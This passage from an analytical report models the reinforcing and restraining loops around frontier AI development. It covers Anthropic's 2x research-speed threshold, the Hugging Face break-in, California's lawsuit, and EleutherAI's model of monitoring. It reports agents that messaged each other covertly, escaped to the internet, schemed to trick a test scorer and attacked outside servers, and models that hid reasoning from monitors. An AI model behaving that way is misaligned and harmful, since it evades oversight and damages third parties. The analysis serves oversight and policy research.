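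METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for this question. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive, but it means competition also leads developers to withhold the figures needed to measure the loop.

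Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR cautions that this does not mean research is eight times as fast, though some colleagues dispute the details of his argument. A ten-day project might consist of five days of coding and five of thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes 5.6 days. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

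### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic treats this acceleration as a danger sign in its safety policy. As Cotra explains, the company reaches the policy's threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated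 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

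The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so someone has to judge whether the evidence meets the threshold. Until November that was mostly Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to decide late. The evidence has also sometimes been weak. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's previous risk report for relying on a staff survey with a flawed sample size and framing. In Anthropic's favor, the company invited the evaluator that contradicted it and declared the threshold met less than a week after METR published.

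### Does safety research speed up as much?

If AI sped up safety research as much as capability research, the faster pace would be less worrying. Suppose a company needs ten weeks of safety work for every 26 weeks of capability progress, so safety takes 38 percent of the time available. If capability work then doubles in speed, the same progress takes 13 weeks. If safety work also doubles in speed, it takes five weeks, which is still 38 percent. If it becomes only 50 percent faster, it takes 6.7 weeks, or 51 percent. If it doesn't speed up at all, it takes ten of the 13 weeks, and managers in a hurry will want to shorten it. This example leaves out the additional safety work that more capable models probably need.

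AI agents are probably most useful for safety problems that researchers already know how to measure. If a test scored how often a model deceived its users, for example, an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. METR's evidence of faster capability research likewise comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. But much safety research consists of discovering which failures to measure, and a method that works on a small model may not work on the strongest ones. AI therefore probably speeds up some safety work greatly and the rest less than it speeds up capability research.

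AI labor also moves between projects more easily than people do. A company needs months to hire and train more safety researchers, but it can reassign AI agents and the computing power they run on in an afternoon. That could help safety in an emergency, but it also makes it easy to temporarily divert both from safety work before a deadline. As AI does more of the work, the company also depends less on employees who might object or resign.

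### Safeguards on models in internal use

When developers use their strongest models for research, they are already deploying them, sometimes with less protection than the public versions have. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a briefing at which Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and with safeguards switched off.

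Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged this for particular tests. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off in the test where its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. These admissions don't show how common the practice is in everyday research. Chan thought missing safeguards may have contributed to some recent incidents, but didn't name one.

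Developers can have a good reason to remove some safeguards. For example, a test of how well a model can hack is useless if the model refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring what the model does. OpenAI had some monitoring during the Hugging Face incident, but it failed to flag the agents' behavior, so switching safeguards on may not be enough. Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

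The capability trap is likely to weaken internal safeguards. Building a secure test environment takes researchers' time, so postponing it speeds up this month's experiments, and in most months nothing goes wrong as a result.

### Employees as a restraint

Staff can push the other way because developers still need them. Mills reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to her sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They had learned to get around safeguards when cheating raised their scores, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

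Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but not a survey. Alarmed employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Still, the employees' doubts concern specific models they have worked with rather than some future system.

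OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model because it needed more security. That delay is the only step in either reply that had already slowed a company's work, and the spokesperson did not say whether employees' objections contributed to it.

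## How accidents, law and public concern restrain developers

Employees can object before a model hurts anyone. Outsiders usually act only afterward, once they have learned of the harm and worked out who caused it:

harm → (+) public concern → (+) lost customers, lawsuits and laws → (+) safety effort → (−) harm

This loop has one negative link, so it is balancing. Customers can leave within days, but they mostly react to faults in the products they use, not to harm a company does to other people. Lawyers can sue on behalf of those people, which takes months. Legislators can set rules for every developer, including those that have not yet had an accident, but they often need years.

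### From break-in to lawsuit

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long these steps can take. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended the agents to work without internet access but let them fetch software from an internal server. On May 12, one agent left a note there for others. Agents began using the server to exchange messages, and later found a way to reach the internet through it.

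An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the server, and the managers who handled the outage did not know about the message board. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By July 8, agents had set up a new board. OpenAI had reacted within a day to the outage, which was easy to see, but did not address its cause.

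Three days later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning was mostly about how the test's automated scorer worked and how to trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents were trying to pass, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

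KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. On July 17, still unaware of the link, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The table counts days from July 11, when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Day |
|---|---|---|
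| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note on the message board | −60 |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access | about −45 |
| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility | 10 |
| August 24 | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | 44 |
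| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 46 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to write *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to analyze only July 7 to 13. That period excluded the warnings OpenAI's staff missed in May and most of the agents' later attack on the company's own computers, in which the agents gained full control of a research cluster.

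Meanwhile, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena, and by early September California was also investigating.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. It is also unclear how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost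 control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, whereas OpenAI's August account credits an alert from its own security monitoring on July 19.

### How the delays compare with model releases

OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 a year later, which is about one version every two months if it skipped no numbers. Identifying the culprit took only nine days, but the time between the first internal sighting in late May and the alert on July 19 was almost as long as the gap between versions. The 128 days before California sued were enough for two versions, and a judgment could take much longer. OpenAI was still calling its Astra model "upcoming" on August 26, and people were using it by October.

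OpenAI changed its practices before the lawsuit. By August 26, it had quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also began to require automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

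OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company used hindsight about this incident to improve its monitors. It is also hard to tell from the dates why OpenAI acted. The models' behavior may have alarmed its staff, or its executives may have feared the states, whose letter arrived in August.

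New laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission was scheduled to gain the power to enforce them a year later. That is more than five years from proposal to enforcement, enough time for OpenAI to release over 30 versions at its recent pace.

California acted faster. A legislator introduced a bill on frontier models in February 2024, the governor vetoed it, and a milder law took effect in January 2026. But the break-in fell outside the state's AI law, according to KQED, so California sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

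The federal government could lengthen the delay by removing rules that states have already passed. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might use its authority to override state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes a joint letter from state attorneys general opposing the idea.

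Officials and companies respond faster to harms that are easy to understand. In 2025, parents sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, and within about a month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports more than 100 state laws banning chatbots for children and young adults.

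But progress on one kind of harm may do little about another. Bonta also approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 on the condition that an internal committee review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), but the committee did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

### A model of the path from harm to rule

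In 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, a program in which people try out AI safety research, built a system dynamics model of this path. The model has three layers. The "reality" layer contains technical progress and the market for AI, and the "perception" layer contains the present and future harms that people associate with AI. The "response" layer contains public concern, activism and industry influence, which together shape national and international regulation. Regulation then feeds back into the reality layer by slowing the growth of AI capabilities.

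Four sets of links drive the model:

- Better AI attracts investment and provides better research tools, which lead to still better AI.
- Better AI also helps safety researchers, but more capable systems are harder to control, so safety work can advance and still fall behind.
- As AI improves, it imposes more costs on society and becomes harder to control. Public grievance grows, and regulation follows.
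- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, while companies with money at stake obstruct it.

Every variable runs from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means full AGI, at which point the team expects many of the model's assumptions to fail. The common scale makes the variables easy to combine but hard to measure, since no survey can establish that public grievance is 0.4. The model also treats accidents as a smooth average rate, so it can't show what happens when one scandal dominates the news for a month, although that may be how most AI laws get passed.

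The team's main finding is that each step from harm to rule loses some influence and adds delay. Suppose there are five steps (awareness, grievance, political pressure, a political response and a rule) and each passes on 70 percent of the influence it receives. After the last step, 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, of the original influence remains. If the political response is instead twice as strong as the pressure behind it, 48 percent remains. The team therefore looks for ways to skip or amplify a step, including faster reporting of incidents.

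The Hugging Face case partly fits this. The warning in May did not reach the right managers, and California complains that its subpoenas produced little beyond public information and redacted messages. But fifteen states demanded answers about an attack that injured nobody, so some steps may amplify concern on their own.

The model is weak evidence for the finding, because the team built the losses into it. The team started from written accounts of cause and effect, searched for research that supported or contradicted them, and turned the accounts into equations. When the model produced an implausible result, they reconsidered the logic behind it. This is a good way to find gaps in one's reasoning, which the team regards as the model's main purpose, but it also makes the results likely to match what the team already believed. They had neither the time nor the tools for a sensitivity analysis,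 so nobody knows whether modest changes to the model's settings would reverse its results.

### When limits catch up with growth

The same team made a much smaller model with a sharper result. In it, a capacity grows by feeding on itself, and limits grow in response to the gap between capacity and limits. The simplest equations that fit the team's description are

dK/dt = a × (K − L)

dL/dt = c × (K − L)

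K is capacity and L is the limits on it. Only the unrestrained part, K − L, produces growth. The rate a measures how fast it does so, and c measures how fast people turn the gap into new limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(K − L)/dt = (a − c) × (K − L).

If c is smaller than a, the gap grows exponentially and capacity does too. If they are equal, the gap never changes, so capacity grows by the same amount each year. If c is larger, the gap shrinks toward zero and capacity levels off at

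K(0) + a × (K(0) − L(0)) / (c − a).

These three outcomes match those the team reports. As the team also found, only the ratio of c to a determines which one occurs, while the starting values and overall speed affect the timing and the final level. The table starts with a capacity of 1, no limits and a = 0.5 per year.

| c | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
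| 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | levels off at 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | levels off at 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | grows steadily |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 23.4 | grows exponentially |

A restraint that only just outpaces growth still stops it, but at three times the level a strong restraint allows. Delay also raises that level. With c = 1, capacity levels off at 5.4 instead of 2 if nobody responds for the first two years.

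The model's assumptions favor regulators. Its limits never expire, no court strikes them down, and developers don't use their growing wealth to fight them. The model also holds the parameter a constant. If AI speeds up AI research, a rises, and legislators have no similar way to raise c. With c = 1, capacity levels off when a is 0.5 but grows indefinitely if a doubles to 1.

### A market that becomes careful for a while

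Losses can restrain AI without any new law. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modeled an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents divert some of it to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without doing the work. Diversion makes a loss that hits the whole economy more likely. If X is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous it is, the probability of such a loss is

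1 − e^(−ξX).

A balancing loop operates through prices. When agents divert more capacity from useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI earns more. Pinter assumes that agents give some weight to their firm's profits as well as to the test score, so the higher return leads them to move capacity back to useful work.

In one version of the model, a loss destroys 20 percent of the economy's income. People have less to invest, so AI capacity in the next period is 20 percent smaller. Useful AI is scarcer, so agents divert less of it, and the probability of another loss drops from 4.88 to 2.97 percent. By the formula above, diversion must have fallen by about 40 percent, twice as much as capacity. Diversion and risk rise again as savings rebuild the capacity, because nobody has changed the agents or how firms supervise them.

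Pinter assumes that AI capacity wears out completely each period, so one bad period shrinks it quickly, but real chips last for years. Investors may also keep investing as before after a smaller accident. Four months after the Hugging Face attack, they bought Anthropic's shares in a record listing, though a competitor's agents had carried out the attack.

The price loop can also fail. If firms expect a disaster to wipe out their profits, useful work is worth less to an agent, but the agent's test score keeps its full value. This encourages diversion, which makes a disaster more likely, creating a reinforcing loop. With one set of invented numbers, the same economy can settle with about 3 percent or about 87 percent of its capacity diverted.

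Pinter asked four AI systems to estimate realistic values. Their twelve central assessments imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity and that the yearly probability of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. But two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent. These figures are guesses, and Pinter suggests estimating the model from data on what agents actually do.

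### How restraints turn into pressures

Growth gives developers the means to weaken the laws that would slow them:

growth → (+) money for lobbying → (−) strictness of the law → (−) growth

This loop is reinforcing because it has two negative links. A company that spent 0.1 percent of its revenue on lobbying would spend about $67 million a year at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate. That amount would double whenever revenue doubled, while the legislators' staff stayed the same size. The AI Safety Camp model includes a similar loop, in which the economy also comes to depend on AI, making a pause harder to propose.

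Companies can also fight laws in court. In December 2025, days before a California law on disclosing training data was due to take effect, xAI sued to block it. Bloomberg's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that training data are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A commercial motive doesn't make a company's constitutional argument wrong. Lobbying can also strengthen the law, as Amodei and others claim to want, so a modeler would need to know which bills the lobbying money supported or opposed.

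Voluntary pledges can relieve public concern without reducing harm. When a company promises to be careful, legislators feel less need to act. This does no damage if the company keeps its promise, since there is less harm to prevent, but otherwise the balancing loop weakens while the danger stays the same. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but California alleges that the company then broke its own policies.

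A pledge can also strengthen the law, because a promise made to reassure the public can later be used against the company in court. California, for example, is suing partly over statements it considers misleading. The risk of such lawsuits gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vaguer ones.

Fear of a rival country can make an accident intensify the competition between developers instead of slowing it. A break-in by AI agents shows that they are powerful as well as dangerous, and officials may conclude that they can't let China get ahead. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that recent events in China undercut this reasoning. Tencent published an 81-page safety report with outside evaluations, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, and Chinese officials announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle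 of AI systems.

These steps are recent, and Thorbecke doubts that they will be enough. Still, they are evidence against the claim that Chinese companies will ignore safety whatever happens. A safety report doesn't show whether China would slow down if American developers did.

### Are existing law and market discipline enough?

The Hugging Face case also gives skeptics of new regulation a good argument. California was able to sue under broad old laws whose authors never imagined this kind of harm, even though the AI law it had written for such systems did not cover the break-in. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks. OpenAI also paused training at considerable cost before California sued. In response to the lawsuit, the company said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI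 of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

Investors may also restrain developers. Thorbecke suggests that American technology companies may be learning that they can't please investors with products too dangerous to deploy. Developers can also argue that they know their systems better than legislators do, and that a law passed this year may require safeguards that are obsolete by next year.

Pinter's model partly supports the skeptics. With one sector, firms install too much AI capacity because each ignores the risk it adds for everyone else, and a small coordinated cut makes people better off. With two sectors, cutting capacity in the wrong one can make people worse off. Requiring more checks on AI agents doesn't always help either, since it can raise wages and make useful AI work less profitable. Shifting some spending from capacity to checks does help in the one-sector case.

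Lawsuits and markets restrain developers only after an accident that people survive, notice and can trace to a company. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. But customers and courts can't respond to accidents they never hear about, and according to California, OpenAI has not disclosed the full list of its losses of control. An accident could also be too large for anyone to compensate the victims. One of the outside investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

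Skeptics could reasonably reply that people have often predicted a final warning and then received another. The two sides disagree partly about how dangerous the next accidents will be, which neither can know, and partly about whether OpenAI loses control of its agents less often than it did before July. The company could help settle the second question by publishing how many incidents it had and how many tests it ran each month.

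## Joining the loops in one simulation

A developer can face a strong rival, a large computing bill, misleading benchmark scores and a shrinking safety team all at once, while courts are still dealing with an accident from the year before. Two equations joining these loops are enough to show why timing matters so much. Their numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how strong any of the loops is.

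Let P be the pressure on developers to release early, measured from a level at which they still test adequately. A negative P means that they are more cautious than they need to be. Let B be the restraint that accidents, law and public concern exert on that pressure:

dP/dt = g × P − B

dB/dt = (k × P − B) / τ

Here g is the net gain of the reinforcing loops, k is how much restraint each unit of pressure eventually produces, and τ is the delay in years. If pressure jumps to a new level and stays there, restraint moves about 63 percent of the way to k × P in τ years.

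Suppose that four loops (rivalry, capital, measured scores, and staff and AI research labor) each add 0.3 a year to g, the growth rate of pressure. Pressure also decays at a rate of 0.5 a year as deadlines pass and rivals' launches lose their novelty. Then g is 4 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.7, and without restraint pressure doubles in about a year.

### When the pressure dies down

To find out whether a disturbance fades, suppose that P and B both change in proportion to e^(λt). The first equation then gives B = (g − λ) × P, and the second gives (1 + τλ) × B = k × P. Combining them produces a quadratic equation:

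λ² + (1/τ − g) × λ + (k − g)/τ = 0

Its two solutions add up to g − 1/τ and multiply to (k − g)/τ. Pressure dies down only if both solutions are negative (or, if they are complex numbers, have negative real parts). That requires a negative sum and a positive product, which gives two conditions:

k > g and τ < 1/g

The first condition is that k must be larger than g, because once restraint has fully responded, B equals k × P and pressure changes at the rate (g − k) × P. The second is that restraint must respond quickly enough, however strong it is. With g at 0.7, the longest safe delay is 1/0.7, or about 1.4 years.

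| Case | g | k | τ (years) | Length of one swing (years) | Each peak relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow restraint | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3 | 13.0 | 10.9 |
| Fast restraint | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.02 |
| Slow restraint, twice as strong | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Slow restraint, one loop removed | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Slow restraint, two loops removed | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3 | 9.3 | 0.34 |

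With a three-year delay and an initial pressure of 1, pressure climbs to 2.1 in about two and a half years. Restraint keeps building in response to that peak and pushes pressure down to −7 by the ninth year. Legislators then relax, and pressure peaks again at 23 in the sixteenth year. Real pressure would not swing so far, because companies would fail or legislators would run out of rules to add. With a six-month delay, pressure peaks at 1.1 after four months, and the next peak is below 0.03.

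Doubling k makes the swings in the slow case shorter, but they still grow by about 20 percent a year, because a stronger restraint that arrives late also pushes harder at the wrong time. Removing two of the four reinforcing loops stabilizes the slow case by lowering g to 0.1, which raises the longest safe delay to ten years. Removing one loop is not quite enough, because the longest safe delay is then two and a half years.

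In this simulation, restraint fades when the pressure fades. In the small AI Safety Camp model, by contrast, limits never relaxed once people had imposed them, so strength alone determined whether growth stopped.

### What the two equations leave out

The model treats the whole industry as one company with one level of pressure. It adds the four loops as if they were independent, though a rival's release may also frighten investors. It holds the gains constant, treats accidents as a smooth average and leaves out lobbying. High pressure doesn't always lead to harm, since a developer under pressure may be lucky.

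The longest safe delay also depends on the form of the delay. In these equations, restraint starts to respond immediately and then builds up, but a lawsuit or a law may have no effect for a while and then take full effect. With such a fixed delay, the longest safe delay falls from 1.4 years to about ten months if k is 1.5. If k is 3, it is only five and a half months, so strengthening the restraint makes the problem worse.

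Another assumption is that restraint takes away the same amount of pressure whether pressure is high or low. Suppose it removes a fraction of the pressure instead:

dP/dt = (g − B) × P

Now the swings fade however long the delay is, and pressure settles at g/k. This is 0.47 if k is 1.5 and 0.23 if k is 3, so doubling the restraint halves the remaining pressure. The delay still affects the first surge, in which pressure rises by about 55 percent with a three-year delay and by 10 percent with a six-month one. Shortening the delay therefore helps in all three versions, while the benefit of a stronger restraint depends on an assumption that nobody has tested.

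### A model with calibrated numbers

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a larger model that takes some of its numbers from measurements. It divides the AI labor that goes into building the next generation of AI into two kinds. Cooperative labor supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same, while uncooperative labor tends to produce uncooperative successors.

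Cooperative AI and human developers sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and uncooperative AI also reproduces itself. Monitoring discovers misbehavior, and repair gradually corrects what monitoring has found. Meanwhile, new kinds of misbehavior that nobody can yet detect accumulate as systems become more complex and as uncooperative AI avoids detection. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* pictures monitoring as a lamp in a thickening fog. If s is the stock of repaired problems, b the known but unrepaired ones and e the undetected ones, repair reaches this fraction of uncooperative work:

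s / (b + s + e)

Monitoring data from OpenAI and audits by Google DeepMind suggest that models misbehave in about 2.5 percent of cases. EleutherAI assumes that monitors catch half of all misbehavior, which puts the true starting share at 5 percent. It bases the speed of repair on audits in which Anthropic's scores for known misbehavior halved about every four months. Other values have much less support. EleutherAI calculated a leakage of 6.2 percent by assuming that today's uncooperative share is in balance. It also assumed that the uncooperative and cooperative pools reproduce at the same rate, because it had no evidence either way.

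With these central values, the uncooperative share rises from 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent. About 1.4 years after AI labor overtakes human labor, the share passes 10 percent, which EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk.

The uncooperative share balances at 25 percent. For each unit of AI labor, the cooperative three-quarters leak 0.75 × 0.062 = 0.047 and the uncooperative quarter reproduces 0.25, for a total of 0.297. By then monitoring covers only about a third of misbehavior, and repair removes 19 percent of the total, which leaves 0.24. Total output is about 0.96 because developers discard some of the work they catch. The uncooperative share of output is therefore 0.24 / 0.96, which is again 25 percent.

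The share would fall below 10 percent if leakage were about half the estimate, or if uncooperative AI reproduced about 30 percent less effectively than cooperative AI. It would also fall below 10 percent if developers did about three times as much monitoring or repaired known problems about six times as fast. Faster repair alone cannot push the share much below 8 percent, because developers can repair only the problems they have found.

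If monitoring effort is halved, the same equations have no balance point below 100 percent. EleutherAI considers the model uninformative at such high shares, so the exact endpoint means little, but a moderate cut in monitoring clearly does a lot of damage.

The model leaves out whatever would make a developer cut monitoring. EleutherAI holds policy fixed, so monitoring effort stays in proportion to AI development whatever rivals release or investors demand, and executives do not react when they see more misbehavior. Pressures from rivalry, capital, scores and staff would have to be added as changes in monitoring and repair. The 25 percent figure would be too optimistic if those pressures reduced either one, and too pessimistic if rising misbehavior alarmed executives into spending more.

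EleutherAI also ran the model many times with seven parameters drawn at random from wide ranges, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of the runs. That figure depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose, so it is not the probability that things will go well. The runs are more useful for finding warning signs. Of the runs in which observed misbehavior was no higher than today when AI labor matched human labor, 60 percent ended well, compared with 29 percent of those in which it was higher. But every good run had a bad counterpart in which observed misbehavior looked almost the same. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three warning indicators from models of populations and ecosystems.

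EleutherAI found support for its prediction that newer audits will find more misbehavior in the same AI models. Anthropic's reports show this pattern when older models are rescored with newer versions of an auditing tool. But the AI systems that judge the answers also changed between reports, so the newer audits may just be stricter. The prediction would also follow from almost any theory in which audits improve, and it provides little evidence on whether the uncooperative share will reach 25 percent. A sharper prediction, still unresolved, is that if policy does not change, observed misbehavior will start to curve upward as AI does more of the development work.

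Another weakness is that EleutherAI treats all observed misbehavior as if it reproduced itself, although almost none does today, so the central result looks too high. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5 percent.

### How modelers test a model

The main principle of system dynamics, according to Barlas (1994) in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, is that a model must produce the "right behavior for the right reasons". Barlas therefore recommends testing a model's structure before comparing its output with history. A good fit doesn't justify an equation that contradicts what people know about the real system.

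The easiest test is to check the units. Every term in the equation for dP/dt has to be an amount of pressure per year, which works if g and k are both rates per year and τ is in years. Because g is a rate per year, 1/g is a time in years and can serve as a limit on a delay. A scaling factor with no real-life meaning is not an acceptable fix for a mismatch.

The next test uses extreme conditions, because people often know what would happen in them even without data. With no pressure and a great deal of restraint, the first version of the two-equation model drives pressure far below zero, as though companies would test their systems forever. The version in which restraint removes a fraction of the pressure passes this test, since pressure can't fall below zero. That is a reason to prefer it when pressure moves far from its usual level.

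Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions matter most. If each reinforcing loop adds 0.2 a year instead of 0.3, g drops to 0.3 and the longest safe delay is 3.3 years. If each adds 0.4, g is 1.1 and the longest safe delay is about 11 months. Modest errors in the loop strengths cause large errors in the delay because g is a small difference between larger numbers. Barlas would also have the modeler ask whether real companies are that sensitive to changes in loop strength.

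The modeler compares the simulation with history only after that. Barlas compares patterns, such as the timing and height of peaks, rather than values on particular dates. Standard significance tests are of little help because they assume independent observations, whereas each year's pressure depends heavily on the year before. They are also best suited to rejecting a model, and failing to reject one because the data are too few is very weak evidence that it is right.

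A harder test is to predict data that the modeler did not use. For example, one could fit a model to developers' testing times up to the end of 2025, then predict how they changed after California's law took effect in January 2026. Barlas describes a similar test, in which a model has to reproduce how the real system behaved after someone altered it. This test is closer to what a policymaker needs, since every intervention alters the system.

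Barlas considers a model valid if it is useful for its purpose, even if it is not a true copy of reality. By that standard, the two equations are good enough to show how a late restraint can fail, but not to choose the date by which a law must take effect.

### Different structures can fit the same history

Imagine that someone had managed to measure the pressure on developers for two years. One modeler explains the data with the slow restraint from the first table. Another assumes that there is no restraint at all and that pressure levels off on its own, perhaps because companies run out of testing to cut:

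dP/dt = 1.167 × P × (1 − P/2.368)

| Year | Slow restraint | No restraint, pressure levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 1.35 | 2.34 |
| 5 | −0.09 | 2.36 |

For the first two years, the curves differ by less than half a percent, far less than the error in any realistic measurement of pressure. After five years, pressure has disappeared in one model and is near its maximum in the other. Lawmakers should act faster in the first model, but in the second they would have to create a restraint, because there is none to speed up.

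Even a modeler who knows the right structure may not be able to find its parameters. Unrestrained growth of 0.7 a year could come from four loops of 0.3 and a decay of 0.5, or from one loop of 0.9, three of 0.1 and the same decay. With the second set, removing two of the weak loops leaves g at 0.5 and the longest safe delay at two years, which is still too short for the three-year case. Removing only the strong loop makes g negative. The modeler can't tell from the history of total growth which loop is the strong one.

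Modelers call this a problem of identifiability, and it is severe when modeling AI developers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether more research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can, AI researchers could keep speeding up AI research even when chips are scarce. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor and computing power are substitutes in one version but complements in the other, which accounts for the growing size of the leading models and implies that chips would hold research back.

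Four companies over eleven years would provide 44 yearly observations, but Anthropic has existed only since 2021 and DeepSeek since 2023. The companies also react to one another and face the same chip shortages, so their histories are not independent. Their behavior may also change during the period, so an estimate of a loop's strength from the years before Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models may no longer hold.

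More data of the same kind may not help. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked AI agents to build simulation models of physical devices from descriptions and measurements. For a battery-driven motor, the successful models used at least 13 structures and two physical mechanisms of energy loss. One model matched the data almost to the limit of the sensor noise, including data from a validation experiment and five further experiments that no agent had seen. But its simulated motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is impossible.

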